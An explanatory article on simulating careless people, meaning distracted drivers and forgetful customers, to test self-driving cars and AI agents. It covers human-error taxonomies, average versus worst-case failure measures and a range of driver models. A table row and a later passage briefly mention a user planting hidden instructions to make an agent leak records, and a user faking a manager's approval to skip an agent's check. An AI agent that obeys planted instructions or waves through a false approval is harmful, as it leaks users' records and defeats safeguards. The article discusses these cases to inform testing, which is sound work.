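# Simulating careless people to test AI agents and self-driving cars

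## How does testing against careless people differ from testing against attackers?

Developers of self-driving cars and AI agents do much of their testing in simulation, with simulated people. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks for someone by using tools such as a booking database or an email account. The car has to cope with other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and the agent has to cope with its user. The system under test is the car or agent the tester wants to evaluate. A behaviour model is the program that decides what a simulated person does next in a given situation.

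Many of the people who cause trouble for AI agents and self-driving cars don't mean to. A driver glances at a phone and drifts over the line, or a customer asks for a refund and forgets to say that she paid with a gift card. Security testers imitate people who cause trouble on purpose. Testing against carelessness requires different simulated people and a different way of calculating the results, so a system can look better than another on one test and worse on the other.

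### Simulations in which both sides react

The easiest way to fill a simulated road is to replay a recording of real traffic. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduced the nuPlan benchmark for driving software, distinguishes open-loop simulation, where the recorded actions play back, from closed-loop simulation, where the tested car's actions can change events. Suppose a van in the recording merged behind the car while the car held a steady speed, but in the simulation new driving software brakes at that moment. A replayed van continues as recorded and hits the back of the car, and the tester learns very little from the collision. If the van has a behaviour model, its simulated driver sees the brake lights and slows down, or slows down too late because the model had him looking in the mirror. A study of carelessness needs closed-loop simulation in this full sense, where the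 system under test and the simulated people react to each other.

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes opposite flaws in two simpler substitutes for realistic simulated drivers. Replayed cars make human drivers look far too aggressive because they never give way, while cars that follow simple driving rules are too accommodating. Neither is careless in the way people are, because replayed drivers don't notice anything around them and rule-following drivers never miss anything.

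In customer service, the agent and the simulated person affect each other through conversation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to play the customer of a shop or an airline. One simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, and has a preference about what to do if only one of these is possible. She answers each message from the agent based on the conversation so far, and at the end a program compares the shop's database with the correct final state. If she leaves out a detail, an agent that asks a good question may learn it, while an agent that never asks may act without it. The same forgetful customer can therefore cause one agent to fail but not another.

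### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Psychologists were classifying human errors long before anyone wanted to simulate them. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined roughly 1,000 incidents and defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. In Norman's account, a skilled person sets only the general intention, and practised routines then run largely by themselves, each part starting when conditions seem right. A routine that is stronger than the intended one can take over. Norman gives the example of driving to the fish store along a road that is almost the same as the road home. If the intention to turn off is not active enough at the junction, the driver goes home instead. In another example, typing the word "edit" as ordinary text while a text editor was in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript.

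In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, James Reason sorts errors by what the person intended. An action that does not go as planned is a slip, or a lapse if memory failed. For example, a doctor who means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip. An action that goes as planned is a mistake if the plan was inadequate, as when a doctor uses the wrong formula to calculate a dose. In all of these human errors, an act or omission departs from what the person intended or rests on a wrong belief, and the person does not wish to do harm. In a violation, by contrast, the person knows the rule and breaks it. Reason's *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* describes violations as usually deliberate but without malice.

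| Type | What happens | A driver | A user of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The action is not the one intended | Means to brake and presses the accelerator | Means to cancel the June booking and types "July" |
| Lapse | Memory fails | Forgets to turn the headlights on | Forgets to mention the second passenger |
| Mistake | The plan is wrong | Believes she has priority and pulls out | Believes rebooking is free and orders it |
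| Violation | The person knowingly breaks a rule | Speeds because he is late | Gives the agent a colleague's password to save time |
| Attack | The person wants failure or damage | Brakes hard to cause a crash | Plants hidden instructions to make the agent leak records |

Human errors follow patterns, and a behaviour model has to reproduce them. Reason argues that omissions are the most frequent type of error and that about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips are strong habits intruding where they do not belong. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker under a low railway bridge, killing six people, on a route he normally drove in a single-decker. He drove the route as he usually did, even though he was in a different bus. Adding random noise to a simulated driver's steering would not produce that accident. Similarly, adding typing errors to a simulated customer's messages would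 not produce a traveller who usually flies from London and gives London out of habit when a trip starts in Leeds.

Violations seem to need a different mechanism from errors. Reason, Manstead and colleagues (1990), in *Errors and violations on the roads*, asked 520 drivers how often they did various things wrong and found three separate clusters: violations, dangerous errors and fairly harmless lapses. (The questionnaire's definition of a lapse depends partly on how little harm it does, so it does not quite match the one in the table.) Violations declined with age, but errors did not. *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement* (1995), a later survey of more than 1,600 drivers, found the same three groups. These are self-reports, and drivers can't report errors they didn't notice, but the pattern suggests that a simulated driver with limited attention and memory will make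 errors without ever speeding. To commit violations, it also needs motives such as hurry, enjoyment and a view of what other drivers think acceptable. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) lists both the differences between aggressive and defensive drivers and the mental processes behind human error as separate requirements for simulated traffic.

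### Where carelessness shades into attack

Reason separates sabotage from other rule-breaking by asking whether the person wanted to damage the system. This distinction is enough to sort the clear cases, and it explains why attacks need their own tests. An attacker looks for an input that breaks the system and then reuses it. A careless person neither knows where the weak points are nor looks for them. Her errors depend on habit, memory and attention, and to some extent on the system's design. British studies of trains passing signals at danger, which Reason cites, traced a large share of the cases to a relatively small number of signals. Similarly, a badly worded question from an agent could lead many users to make the same mistake.

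Aggressive driving is harder to classify. Reason counts drivers who speed for pleasure or act on an aggressive streak among the violators. A woman might cut in sharply in front of a self-driving car because she is late, because she has learned that driverless cars always brake, or because she hopes to cause a crash. Her car could follow the same path in all three cases, and a recording of the road would not distinguish them. The motive does affect how often the behaviour will occur. Lateness has nothing to do with the other car's software, but a driver who has learned to expect the software to yield will cut in more often the more reliably it does.

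Users of AI agents present the same difficulty. An impatient user who approves a payment without reading the summary is careless. Another user knowingly takes a shortcut by falsely writing that her manager has approved the payment, to skip a check. By Reason's test her lie is a violation, because she wants the task done and wishes nobody harm, but she is choosing her words for their effect on the agent's safeguards, as an attacker would. It seems best to keep such people in the careless population and warn that a frequency measured this year may be too low next year, once the trick has spread.

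ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers misuse a manufacturer could reasonably foresee but excludes cybersecurity threats. It also excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, even if the person meant no harm, so it leaves out some of Reason's violations.

The word "adversary" is also confusing. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses it for whatever chooses the disturbances in a simulation in order to make the system fail, which in practice is a search algorithm. An adversarial scenario is therefore a test situation chosen because it makes the system fail, and the person in it may just be careless, such as a pedestrian looking at her phone.

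### The average and the worst case

Write *x* for a course of human behaviour in a test, and *F(x)* for the probability that the system fails when it meets that behaviour. Write *p(x)* for the naturalistic distribution, the probabilities with which situations and human actions occur in real use. The expected failure rate is

$$\bar{F} = \sum_x p(x)\,F(x)$$

and the worst case over a permitted set *A* of behaviours is

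$$F_{\text{worst}} = \max_{x \in A} F(x).$$

The second formula does not include the frequencies *p(x)*, so a behaviour in *A* counts equally whether one user in a million shows it or half of them do. The result therefore depends on which behaviours the tester includes in *A*. In a closed loop, the system under test helps create the situations that people respond to, so *p* has to give the probability of each human action in the current situation. Corso and colleagues add a task between the two formulas, finding the most likely behaviour that leads to failure.

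The two measures can differ widely. For example, suppose that 95% of an agent's users give accurate instructions, 4.9% omit a detail and 0.1% use an odd phrasing.

| | Share of users | Agent X fails | Agent Y fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Omit a detail | 4.9% | 40% | 2% |
| Odd phrasing | 0.1% | 0% | 100% |
| **Average failure** | | **1.96%** | **about 0.2%** |
| **Worst case** | | **40%** | **100%** |

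X's average failure rate is 0.049 × 0.40, or 1.96%. Y's is 0.049 × 0.02 plus 0.001 × 1, or 0.198%. Y fails about a tenth as often on average, but its worst-case failure rate is 100%, compared with 40% for X. Over a million conversations X would fail 19,600 times and Y 1,980 times, but anyone who learned the odd phrasing could make Y fail every time. The worst-case ranking also depends on which phrasings the tester permits. If the tester excludes the odd phrasing as too strange, Y's worst case drops to 2% and Y is better on both measures.

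Some measures fall between the average and the worst case. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports an agent's worst run alongside the mean of its worst fifth of runs. A similar measure can be applied to users in the example. Among the 1% of users each agent serves worst, the failure rate is 40% for X and 11.8% for Y. Among the worst-served 0.1%, it is 40% for X and 100% for Y. Which agent ranks higher therefore depends on the size of the tail the tester chooses.

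### Realism and coverage

Realism is how closely simulated behaviour, and its frequency, match those of real people. Montali and colleagues define it as matching the full distribution of human behaviour, and note that a low collision rate is no evidence of it, since simulated cars that never move can avoid colliding with one another. In the two-agent example, suppose the simulated users omit details realistically but in only 0.2% of conversations, when the true figure is 4.9%. X's measured average falls to 0.08% and Y's to about 0.1%, so the tester picks the wrong agent. This error could occur in practice because *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that language models playing users volunteer more information at the start than people do.

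Coverage is how thoroughly a set of tests explores the situations that could cause failure. One measure, described by Corso and colleagues, is the size of the largest region that contains no tests. Sampling users at their true frequencies can leave large gaps. In a sample of 1,000 users, there is a 37% chance that none uses the odd phrasing, which would make Y look about twice as reliable as it is.

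Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, argue that simulated populations for stress tests should span the range of possible people, because matching real proportions gives almost no weight to the rare users who can cause critical failures. They also report that populations built for breadth matched real human trait distributions better than ones designed to mirror population statistics. This suggests that broad coverage need not make a population less realistic, but the evidence comes from simulated people answering questionnaires. It is unclear whether simulated people with a wide range of opinions would also forget things as real people do, such as a booking number.

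### Which question to ask

The average is the right measure when failures do little harm and can be repaired, people aren't looking for weaknesses, and we know roughly how often different behaviors occur. A shop choosing between X and Y for routine exchanges should choose Y. The average also allows comparison with human performance, as in crashes per mile.

Tests against attackers should look for the worst case, because attackers choose how often each input occurs. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty researchers probed AI agents for two weeks to show that critical vulnerabilities existed, and did not try to estimate failure rates. The worst case can also matter when nobody is hostile. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that the mean is a poor summary of losses with a long tail, since an excellent average can hide rare and severe failures. If Y's failure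 on the odd phrasing wiped a customer's account, while every other failure booked the wrong seat, Y would be the worse choice once a wiped account did more than about nineteen times as much harm as a wrong seat. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) proposes selecting test scenarios by how often similar situations arise in use and how much harm a failure would do. Y may also be unfair, because the 0.1% may be the same people every time, perhaps speakers of some dialect, for whom Y never works.

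A tester can use both kinds of test on one system. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the open-source driving program Autoware.Universe in 14 scenarios, some with background vehicles set up to make driving difficult. When a car cut in, they graded each case by how hard the tested car would have to brake and dropped cases that required harder braking than human drivers had been observed to manage, which is one way to define a permitted set. A single collision in three runs counted as failure. They then placed the program in realistic simulated traffic, using importance sampling (testing rare events more often than they occur, then weighting the results to recover the true rate), and estimated about one crash every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Developers could use the scenario results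 to find particular situations to fix and the crash rate to judge how far the program was from being fit for the road.

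## How do driving simulators make a simulated driver err?

The crash rate that Liu and colleagues estimated for Autoware.Universe depends on the simulated human drivers making mistakes about as often as real drivers do. Most traffic simulators have no such drivers. Engineers developed these simulators to study congestion, and a collision would spoil the results. The standard driver models therefore rule collisions out, and anyone who wants careless drivers has to add mistakes to the models.

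### A driver who cannot crash

A common starting point is the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It calculates a driver's acceleration from the movement of the car in front:

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

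Here *v* is the driver's speed, *s* is the gap to the car in front, and *Δv* is the speed at which the gap is closing. The first two terms in the bracket describe driving on an empty road. The driver accelerates at *a* from a standstill, and the acceleration falls to zero as she reaches her desired speed *v*₀. The exponent *δ*, which Treiber and colleagues set to 4, controls how sharply it falls.

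The last term in the bracket is the braking. It divides *s\**, the gap the driver wants, by the actual gap and squares the result, so halving the actual gap quadruples the braking. The desired gap is the sum of *s*₀, the distance she keeps in standing traffic; *vT*, the distance she covers in her preferred time gap *T*; and a further amount if she is catching up with the car in front. That further amount depends on *b*, the deceleration she finds comfortable.

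To see why she never crashes, suppose she approaches a stationary obstacle so fast that the catching-up part of *s\** outweighs the rest. The closing speed is then her own speed, and the braking term becomes

$$a\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2 \approx \frac{v^4}{4bs^2} = \frac{b_k^2}{b}, \qquad b_k=\frac{v^2}{2s}$$

where *b*ₖ is the constant deceleration that would just stop her in time. Take a speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h) and a comfortable deceleration of 1.5 m/s². With the obstacle 100 metres away she needs 1.1 m/s² and brakes at 0.8, leaving some of the work for later. At 50 metres she needs 2.25 and brakes at 3.4, which brings the situation back under control. In both cases her braking settles towards the comfortable value.

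This works only if the driver knows the gap and both speeds exactly at every instant, and if the brakes can produce any deceleration the formula gives. With the obstacle 10 metres away, that is 84 m/s², more than eight times the acceleration of gravity. *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* (2008) attributes the absence of collisions to braking harder than the comfortable limit whenever the gap gets too small. *Simulation to Scaled City* (2018) warns that car-following models are not inherently collision-free, and adds a separate safe-following rule. One likely reason is that simulators update speeds in steps, so their drivers act on slightly old information.

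Treiber and colleagues list accident-free driving among the model's advantages, which it is for simulating traffic jams. *From Behavioral Psychology to Acceleration Modeling* (2014) objects that real drivers do have accidents, and proposes a driver who chooses her acceleration under uncertainty, according to how much risk she will accept. Crashes then result from her risk-taking. This approach suits violations such as speeding or following too closely better than it suits human error, because a driver who drifts into the car ahead while reading a message is failing to notice a risk more than accepting one.

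### What a glance away does

Two cars travel at 15 m/s, 20 metres apart. The lead car brakes at 6 m/s² and stops after 18.75 metres. The driver behind looks away for 1 second just as the lead car starts to brake, then brakes equally hard. She travels 15 metres while looking away and another 18.75 metres while braking, so she stops 5 metres behind the lead car. If she looks away for 2 seconds, she travels 30 metres before braking and hits it.

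Both cars brake equally hard from the same speed, so they need the same distance to stop. The final gap between them is 20 − 15*τ* metres, where *τ* is the follower's delay in seconds, so the follower crashes if *τ* exceeds 20/15, or 1.33 seconds. Beyond that, the impact speed rises steeply.

| Delay before braking | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.0 s | Stops 5 m short |
| 1.3 s | Stops 0.5 m short |
| 1.4 s | Hits the leader at 3.5 m/s |
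| 1.5 s | Hits the leader at 5.5 m/s |
| 2.0 s | Hits the leader at 11 m/s |

A simulator that gets the average glance length right but the longest glances wrong will therefore produce the wrong crashes. Timing matters too, since the same 2-second glance does no harm if the lead car doesn't slow down. The example also simplifies how the lead car slows. *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (Wu, Flannagan and colleagues, 2023) fitted the speeds of struck or nearly struck cars in 132 crashes and 171 near-crashes, and found that they varied too much to be described by a constant deceleration.

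### Distractions at a set rate

The simplest way to add error is to switch a driver's attention off at random. Astarita and Giofré (2019), in *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation*, describe a general scheme with a rate of distraction, *λ*, and a distribution of what the distracted driver then does. A simulator draws the time and kind of error at random, then simulates what follows. A constant *λ* is a problem, they note, because it makes an error equally likely anywhere on a trip, whereas recorded crashes cluster at certain places and in certain traffic conditions.

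The version they ran was deterministic. It takes the traffic that an ordinary simulator has produced and, for every moving vehicle in every second, asks what would happen if the driver became what they call a "zombie". The vehicle carries on at its current speed for a fixed time, between 1 and 7 seconds, either straight ahead or at 15 degrees to the left or right. If its outline overlaps another vehicle's, the program records a crash and calculates the energy the two vehicles absorb:

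$$\Delta K = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{m_1+m_2}\,(\Delta v)^2$$

For two 1,500-kilogram cars meeting at 11 m/s, this comes to about 45 kilojoules. The sum over all the imagined crashes is an index of how dangerous the road is. It isn't a crash rate, because the program treats every driver as distracted in every second.

The method finds crashes that older safety measures miss. Those measures detect vehicles on converging paths, so they miss a car that stops properly at a red light but would have hit someone if its driver had not noticed the light. They also miss cars that pass safely in opposite directions a metre or two apart.

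It treats time more crudely. In the worked example, a zombie follower takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the leader. If the distraction lasts 2 seconds, the cars are still 8 metres apart when it ends, so the program records nothing. But by then the follower is doing 15 m/s and the leader 3 m/s, and braking at 6 m/s² can no longer prevent the crash. In other situations the method will find too many crashes, because nobody else on the road swerves or brakes to avoid the zombie. Astarita and Giofré present the method as a first implementation of the wider scheme, which does allow for evasive action.

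### Glances taken from recorded drivers

Researchers have used recordings of real drivers to set how often, and for how long, simulated drivers look away from the road. The recordings come from SHRP2, an American study that put cameras and sensors in more than 3,300 cars between 2010 and 2013.

*Methodological challenges of scenario generation validation* (Bärgman, Svärd and colleagues, 2023) models rear-end crashes with four causes. The driver looks off the road, follows too closely, brakes less hard than the car allows, or fails to respond at all, as a sleepy driver might. The glances come from SHRP2 and the situations from 103 crashes in a German database. In each simulation, the car in front moves as it did before a real crash, and the result shows whether a driver with a given glance, following distance and braking strength would have hit it. The model covers several of the errors in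 Reason's scheme with very little psychology, and it separates late braking from weak braking, which a simple distraction rate does not.

Wu, Flannagan and colleagues (2024) build a simulated driver from existing models in *Model-Based Generation of Representative Rear-End Crash Scenarios Across the Full Severity Range*. They use a modified Intelligent Driver Model for acceleration but replace its braking with a model based on looming, the rate at which the image of the car ahead grows on the driver's retina. The simulated driver brakes after accumulating enough evidence that the car is looming more than it should. She still picks up part of this signal while looking away, so she may respond quickly when she looks back.

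This model ignores glances away from the road until the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) falls below 5 seconds, which in the worked example happens about 0.6 seconds after the car ahead starts to brake. The model then randomly draws how much longer the driver keeps looking away, based on glances from normal driving.

Wu and colleagues also modeled crashes that no glance model would have predicted. In some German cases, both cars were standing still and the driver behind set off into the car in front. For these crashes, they added a rule that the follower ignores the leader and accelerates at 1.8 m/s². They left out one case in which a driver pressed the accelerator by accident, so the model doesn't include this textbook kind of slip.

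The number of crashes in these simulations is a poor measure of how often people crash. Wu and colleagues kept a simulation only if it ended in a collision about 5 seconds after the start, and then weighted the results to match real crash data. Their simulator models what rear-end crashes look like when they happen, which is enough to test whether an emergency braking system would have prevented them. Testing a self-driving car over a million simulated miles also requires traffic in which nearly all glances away from the road end harmlessly.

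The German database covers only crashes in which someone was hurt, whereas a simulator also produces minor bumps, so the two sets of crashes can differ even if the simulated drivers behave exactly like real ones. A statistical test may also find no significant difference between simulated and real crashes only because there were too few crashes to detect one. It is better to decide beforehand how large a difference would change the safety assessment, and then check whether the data rule out a difference that large.

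### Drivers with limited perception and judgement

Cognitive models try to produce the error from the way people take in and use information, whereas glance models simply specify that the driver looked away. Psychologists have had general cognitive models for decades, among them ACT-R and Soar, which represent perception, memory and movement with limited capacity. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) says these models predict errors from inattention and overload, but that researchers write the rules by hand and the models are hard to scale up to detailed traffic.

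Wang and colleagues describe three newer models built for traffic simulation. In Re:sim, a simulated driver perceives only what lies in her line of sight and field of view. She labels each object (as an oncoming car, for example), picks out the hazards and estimates the risk of collision. An ordinary car-following model then determines how she acts. The stochastic cognitive model, or SCM, has separate components for gathering information, keeping a mental picture of the surroundings, judging the situation, choosing an action and carrying it out. Another component sets the driver's characteristics, including how well she obeys traffic rules. DReaM has a similar structure and focuses on urban junctions.

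A simulated driver can err at several steps. A driver waiting to turn left may never look towards a cyclist, so he is missing from her mental picture. She may see him but misjudge his speed, or judge it correctly but brake too late. The three collisions would look similar to an observer, but a louder horn or a brighter light on the bicycle might prevent the first and not the others. A tester who wants to compare such measures therefore needs a model that includes these steps. Such a model has many settings, each of which needs evidence. Safety testers care most about critical situations. Wang and colleagues note that SCM is supposed to work in them, but that nobody has demonstrated its validity there.

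In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025), Schumann, Engström and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and the self-driving company Waymo tested a cognitive model against human behaviour in emergencies. The model is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience that people act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer. For a driver, this means making progress, staying in lane and not hitting anything.

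The simulated driver perceives the other car only by the size of its image on her retina and by looming, which is how fast that image grows, and she cannot detect looming below a threshold. She imagines several ways the other car might move, favoring those in which its driver obeys the rules. If her current plan looks increasingly bad, surprise accumulates, and she makes a new plan only when the surprise reaches a limit. She then considers a limited number of options and takes 0.2 seconds to move her foot between the pedals.

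One of their runs closely resembles the worked example, with both cars at 15 m/s and a gap of 22.5 metres. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive that the leader was braking, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise, and 0.2 to change pedals. In the worked example, that total of 1.4 seconds would cause a crash even if the driver never looked away. Across short gaps the response time was closer to 1 second, which would leave the 5 metres. Real drivers respond faster when the gap is shorter, and the model reproduced that relationship well over 896 simulated emergencies.

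The more revealing test involved an oncoming car that veered into the driver's lane. In a driving simulator at Leeds, most people avoided the car if it crossed at a steep angle or barely entered the lane, but most crashed when it came straight at them. The model reproduced this pattern. When the car came straight on, the simulated driver's predictions of its path were uncertain and included a return to its own lane, so the driver braked and waited, and collided in 82.3% of runs. Letting the driver consider ten times as many plans reduced this to 51.6%. Limited planning therefore caused a good part of the model's collisions, though this doesn't prove that it causes people's collisions.

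When the oncoming car barely entered the lane, the simulated driver typically steered at least half a second later than people did. The researchers had adjusted the model by hand to the braking and oncoming-car scenarios, so the fit there is weaker evidence than their later test, which applied the same settings to Canadian data on cars that failed to yield at a junction. In all three scenarios, the simulated driver was watching the road and the other vehicle did not respond to her. The model therefore explains how an attentive person can fail in an emergency. It is less informative about how long she would look at her phone, or what happens when she and the other vehicle adapt to each other.

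### Distorting what the driver sees

An easier way to produce faulty perception is to give a competent driving program a false picture of the road. *LLM-based Human-like Traffic Simulation for Self-driving Tests* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called HDSim that does this. A language model first writes a description of a driver, for example an aggressive one who follows closely and ignores speed limits. It then turns the description into rules about how such a person misperceives the road, and writes short programs that apply the rules. To write them, it can use 16 ready-made functions, which move or resize objects or change traffic lights, and 62 example scripts. The short programs alter an overhead image of the surroundings before it reaches the driving program.

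An aggressive driver might see the car in front as further away than it is, and a drunk driver might see straight lane markings as curved. Distortions caused by personality stay fixed for the whole drive, those caused by fatigue or alcohol change periodically, and those caused by distraction occur at random. Since the driving program doesn't change, testers can add a new kind of driver without training anything.

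Li and colleagues filled a simulated town with 30 such drivers and sent self-driving programs through it. InterFuser, which had a perfect driving score of 100 in normal traffic, lost 35.4% of its score when every other driver was distracted, 54.5% when they were all aggressive, and 21.9% when they were all cautious. The paper's headline claim is that HDSim reveals up to 68% more failures, but that figure seems to correspond to a 67.6% fall in another program's driving score, which is a composite measure and not a count of failures. A town full of distracted drivers is a stress test, so the results don't give a crash rate for ordinary traffic.

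Li and colleagues checked the realism of HDSim's drivers using classifiers trained on 3,901 recorded vehicle paths, which five people had labelled as aggressive, cautious, fatigued or distracted. On a 100-point score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, HDSim got about 98 for aggressive and cautious drivers, 72.7 for fatigued drivers and 45 for distracted drivers. An earlier system, ProSim, scored zero for distracted drivers. The labels may partly explain HDSim's low score on distraction, because it is hard to tell from a car's path alone whether its driver was looking at a phone.

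HDSim's aggressive drivers cut in because they misjudge distances, whereas real drivers commit such violations deliberately. Misjudging the gap wouldn't make a simulated driver cut in more often as she learns that self-driving cars yield. Distorting what the driver perceives makes more sense for simulating slips and missed hazards, because drivers who make those errors are acting on a false picture of the situation.

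### Fitting errors to crash records

Liu and colleagues used a much simpler model of error and focused on matching its results to real crashes. Their simulator produces ordinary driving with a standard lane-changing model and the Intelligent Driver Model, whose settings come from two collections of American driving data. They observe that these models cannot generate realistic dangerous events because the models assume crash-free situations.

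They therefore added a human error model. At each step of the simulation, every driver has some probability of starting to neglect their surroundings for a certain time. The driver may then overlook other vehicles, traffic lights or traffic signs, and the rest of the driving model runs as if the overlooked thing were not there. They chose this type of error because an American study identified recognition failures due to inattention as the major factor in crashes.

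Making a simulated driver overlook things can produce many kinds of crash without a separate script for each. A driver who overlooks a red light drives through it, one who overlooks traffic in a roundabout fails to yield, and one who overlooks an oncoming car turns left across its path. The results also depend on what everyone else is doing, so most lapses end without harm, as they do on real roads.

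Liu and colleagues adjusted the error probabilities to fit Michigan crash records from 2016 to 2021. The simulated traffic then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. The mix of crash types and locations was also close to Ann Arbor's. They had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulator's.

The researchers tuned the model to the same kind of records they compared it with, so the close match on crashes mainly shows that the tuning worked. A stronger test would set the probabilities using records from some years or cities and then predict the crashes in others. The Michigan average is also a somewhat arbitrary target, because it includes motorways and country roads, while the simulated course is a small urban network with six signalised intersections and three roundabouts. Still, the model improves on simulated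 traffic that never crashes, and it provided a plausible human baseline for the later crash-rate test of Autoware.Universe.

In all these simulators, only drivers make mistakes. Pedestrians appear in the separate scenario tests by Liu and colleagues, where they cross the road, sometimes away from a crossing, at a constant speed and on a fixed path. They are careless only in that they never look. A real pedestrian might look up halfway and stop, run or step back, and a self-driving car must also handle that uncertainty. To simulate it, testers would need data on where pedestrians and cyclists look and how they react when surprised, comparable to the glance recordings for drivers.

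### Would another mixture of errors fit as well?

Suppose a simulator reproduces both the number of crashes and their types. It would be natural to conclude that its drivers make the right mistakes. To see why this doesn't follow, write *r*ₖ for how often drivers make error *k* per mile, and *c*ⱼₖ for the chance that the error leads to a crash of type *j*. The rate of crashes of type *j* is then

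$$n_j = \sum_k r_k\,c_{jk}$$

Crash records give the number of crashes of each type. If there are more kinds of error than crash types, many combinations of error rates can produce the same totals. Even for a single kind of error, such as distraction, frequent short lapses may cause as many crashes as rare long ones.

In the two-car example, different errors can cause nearly the same crash. The follower who looks away for 2 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² hits the leader at 11 m/s. A follower who reacts after 1 second but brakes at only 2.2 m/s² also hits the leader at 11 m/s, less than two tenths of a second later. A crash report that gives only the type, place and impact speed would not distinguish the two errors.

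The two simulated drivers get different results if the car in front is a self-driving car with gentler software that detects the hazard earlier and brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 6. The driver who looked away for 2 seconds now stops nearly 9 metres short of it, while the driver who brakes weakly still crashes, at about 6 m/s.

| | Leader brakes at 6 m/s² | Leader brakes at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Looks away for 2 s, then brakes at 6 m/s² | Crash at 11 m/s | No crash |
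| Reacts after 1 s, brakes at 2.2 m/s² | Crash at 11 m/s | Crash at 6 m/s |

A simulator in which distraction causes all such crashes would predict that the gentler software eliminates them, while one in which weak braking causes them would predict only milder crashes. Both could match the historical records perfectly. Modeling the wrong cause matters most when the system under test behaves differently from human drivers, because the records show people reacting to other people.

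Bärgman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows for certain what share of crashes each of their four causes accounts for. Matching the types and locations of simulated crashes to those of real crashes, as Liu and colleagues do, narrows the possibilities. For instance, a simulator with too many missed red lights would have too many crashes at junctions. But this helps little with rear-end crashes, because looking away, following too closely and braking weakly all lead to the same type of crash in the same places.

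To separate the causes, researchers need to know what drivers did in the seconds before the crash, and such data are scarce. The German reconstructions that Wu and colleagues used cover 861 rear-end crashes but have no detailed record of the drivers' behaviour, and investigators often had to assume how the cars were moving. In about 15% of the cases in Wu and colleagues' combined data, the following car starts at exactly 50 km/h, probably because the investigators filled in the speed limit. The SHRP2 recordings show where drivers were looking, but only 37 of the rear-end crashes in the study also had estimates of the distance to the car ahead. Near-crashes and glances that end harmlessly are more common. If a simulator had to match these as well as the crashes, far fewer mixtures of errors would fit the data.

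## Do traffic models learned from data reproduce human mistakes?

A hand-built simulator includes only the human mistakes its designers thought of. A model trained on recordings of real traffic might include others, since the recordings show whatever drivers did. Such models now reproduce ordinary driving well, but they crash far more often than people do, and nearly all of those crashes seem to come from faults in the models rather than from human mistakes they learned.

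### Learning by imitation

To train a model of this kind, researchers take a moment from a recording and give a neural network the recent positions of the road users. The network assigns a probability to each thing a driver might do next. The researchers then adjust the network so that what the driver actually did becomes more probable, and they repeat this over millions of moments. Training minimises

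$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)$$

where *a*ₜ is the recorded action at time *t*, *h*ₜ is the traffic up to then, and *π* is the probability that the network gives to the action. To simulate traffic, a computer draws an action for each driver from these probabilities, moves the cars and feeds the new positions back into the network. The models that Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, set out to improve choose each movement from a vocabulary of 2,048 short pieces of motion, much as a language model chooses the next word.

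A network that learned these probabilities perfectly would make human errors at the human rate. One obstacle is that the recordings show only where cars went, so a glance at a phone appears as a driver who carries on when others would have braked. Suppose that 5% of drivers are distracted in some situation and stay distracted for 2 seconds. To reproduce this, a model that moves in steps of 0.4 seconds has to draw "carry on" five times in a row. If it draws each step independently, the chance of this is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million, instead of 5%. A model that takes the last few seconds into account can do better, but it has to learn from examples that a driver who hasn't reacted so far is probably still distracted.

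Examples that end in a crash are very rare. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a standard source, comes from about 103,000 20-second recordings, or 574 hours. At 30 miles an hour, the recording cars would cover about 17,000 miles. At Michigan's rate of 3 crashes per million miles, they would have an expected 0.05 crashes. Even if each car had twenty other moving vehicles in view throughout, the dataset would contain about one crash.

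### Small errors accumulate

A simulated driver whose acceleration is wrong by 0.2 m/s² is 10 centimetres out of place after one second and 6.4 metres out after eight. This drift also puts the car in situations that the training data hardly cover. Recorded drivers seldom have two wheels over the kerb, so the model has few examples of how to get back, and its next prediction is worse. The other simulated drivers then react to the misplaced car.

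Montali and colleagues observed the effect in Wayformer, a model trained only to predict recorded paths. Wayformer scored 0.575 on their realism scale when it made a new prediction twice a second. The score fell to 0.338 when it made one ten times a second, building on its own output more often.

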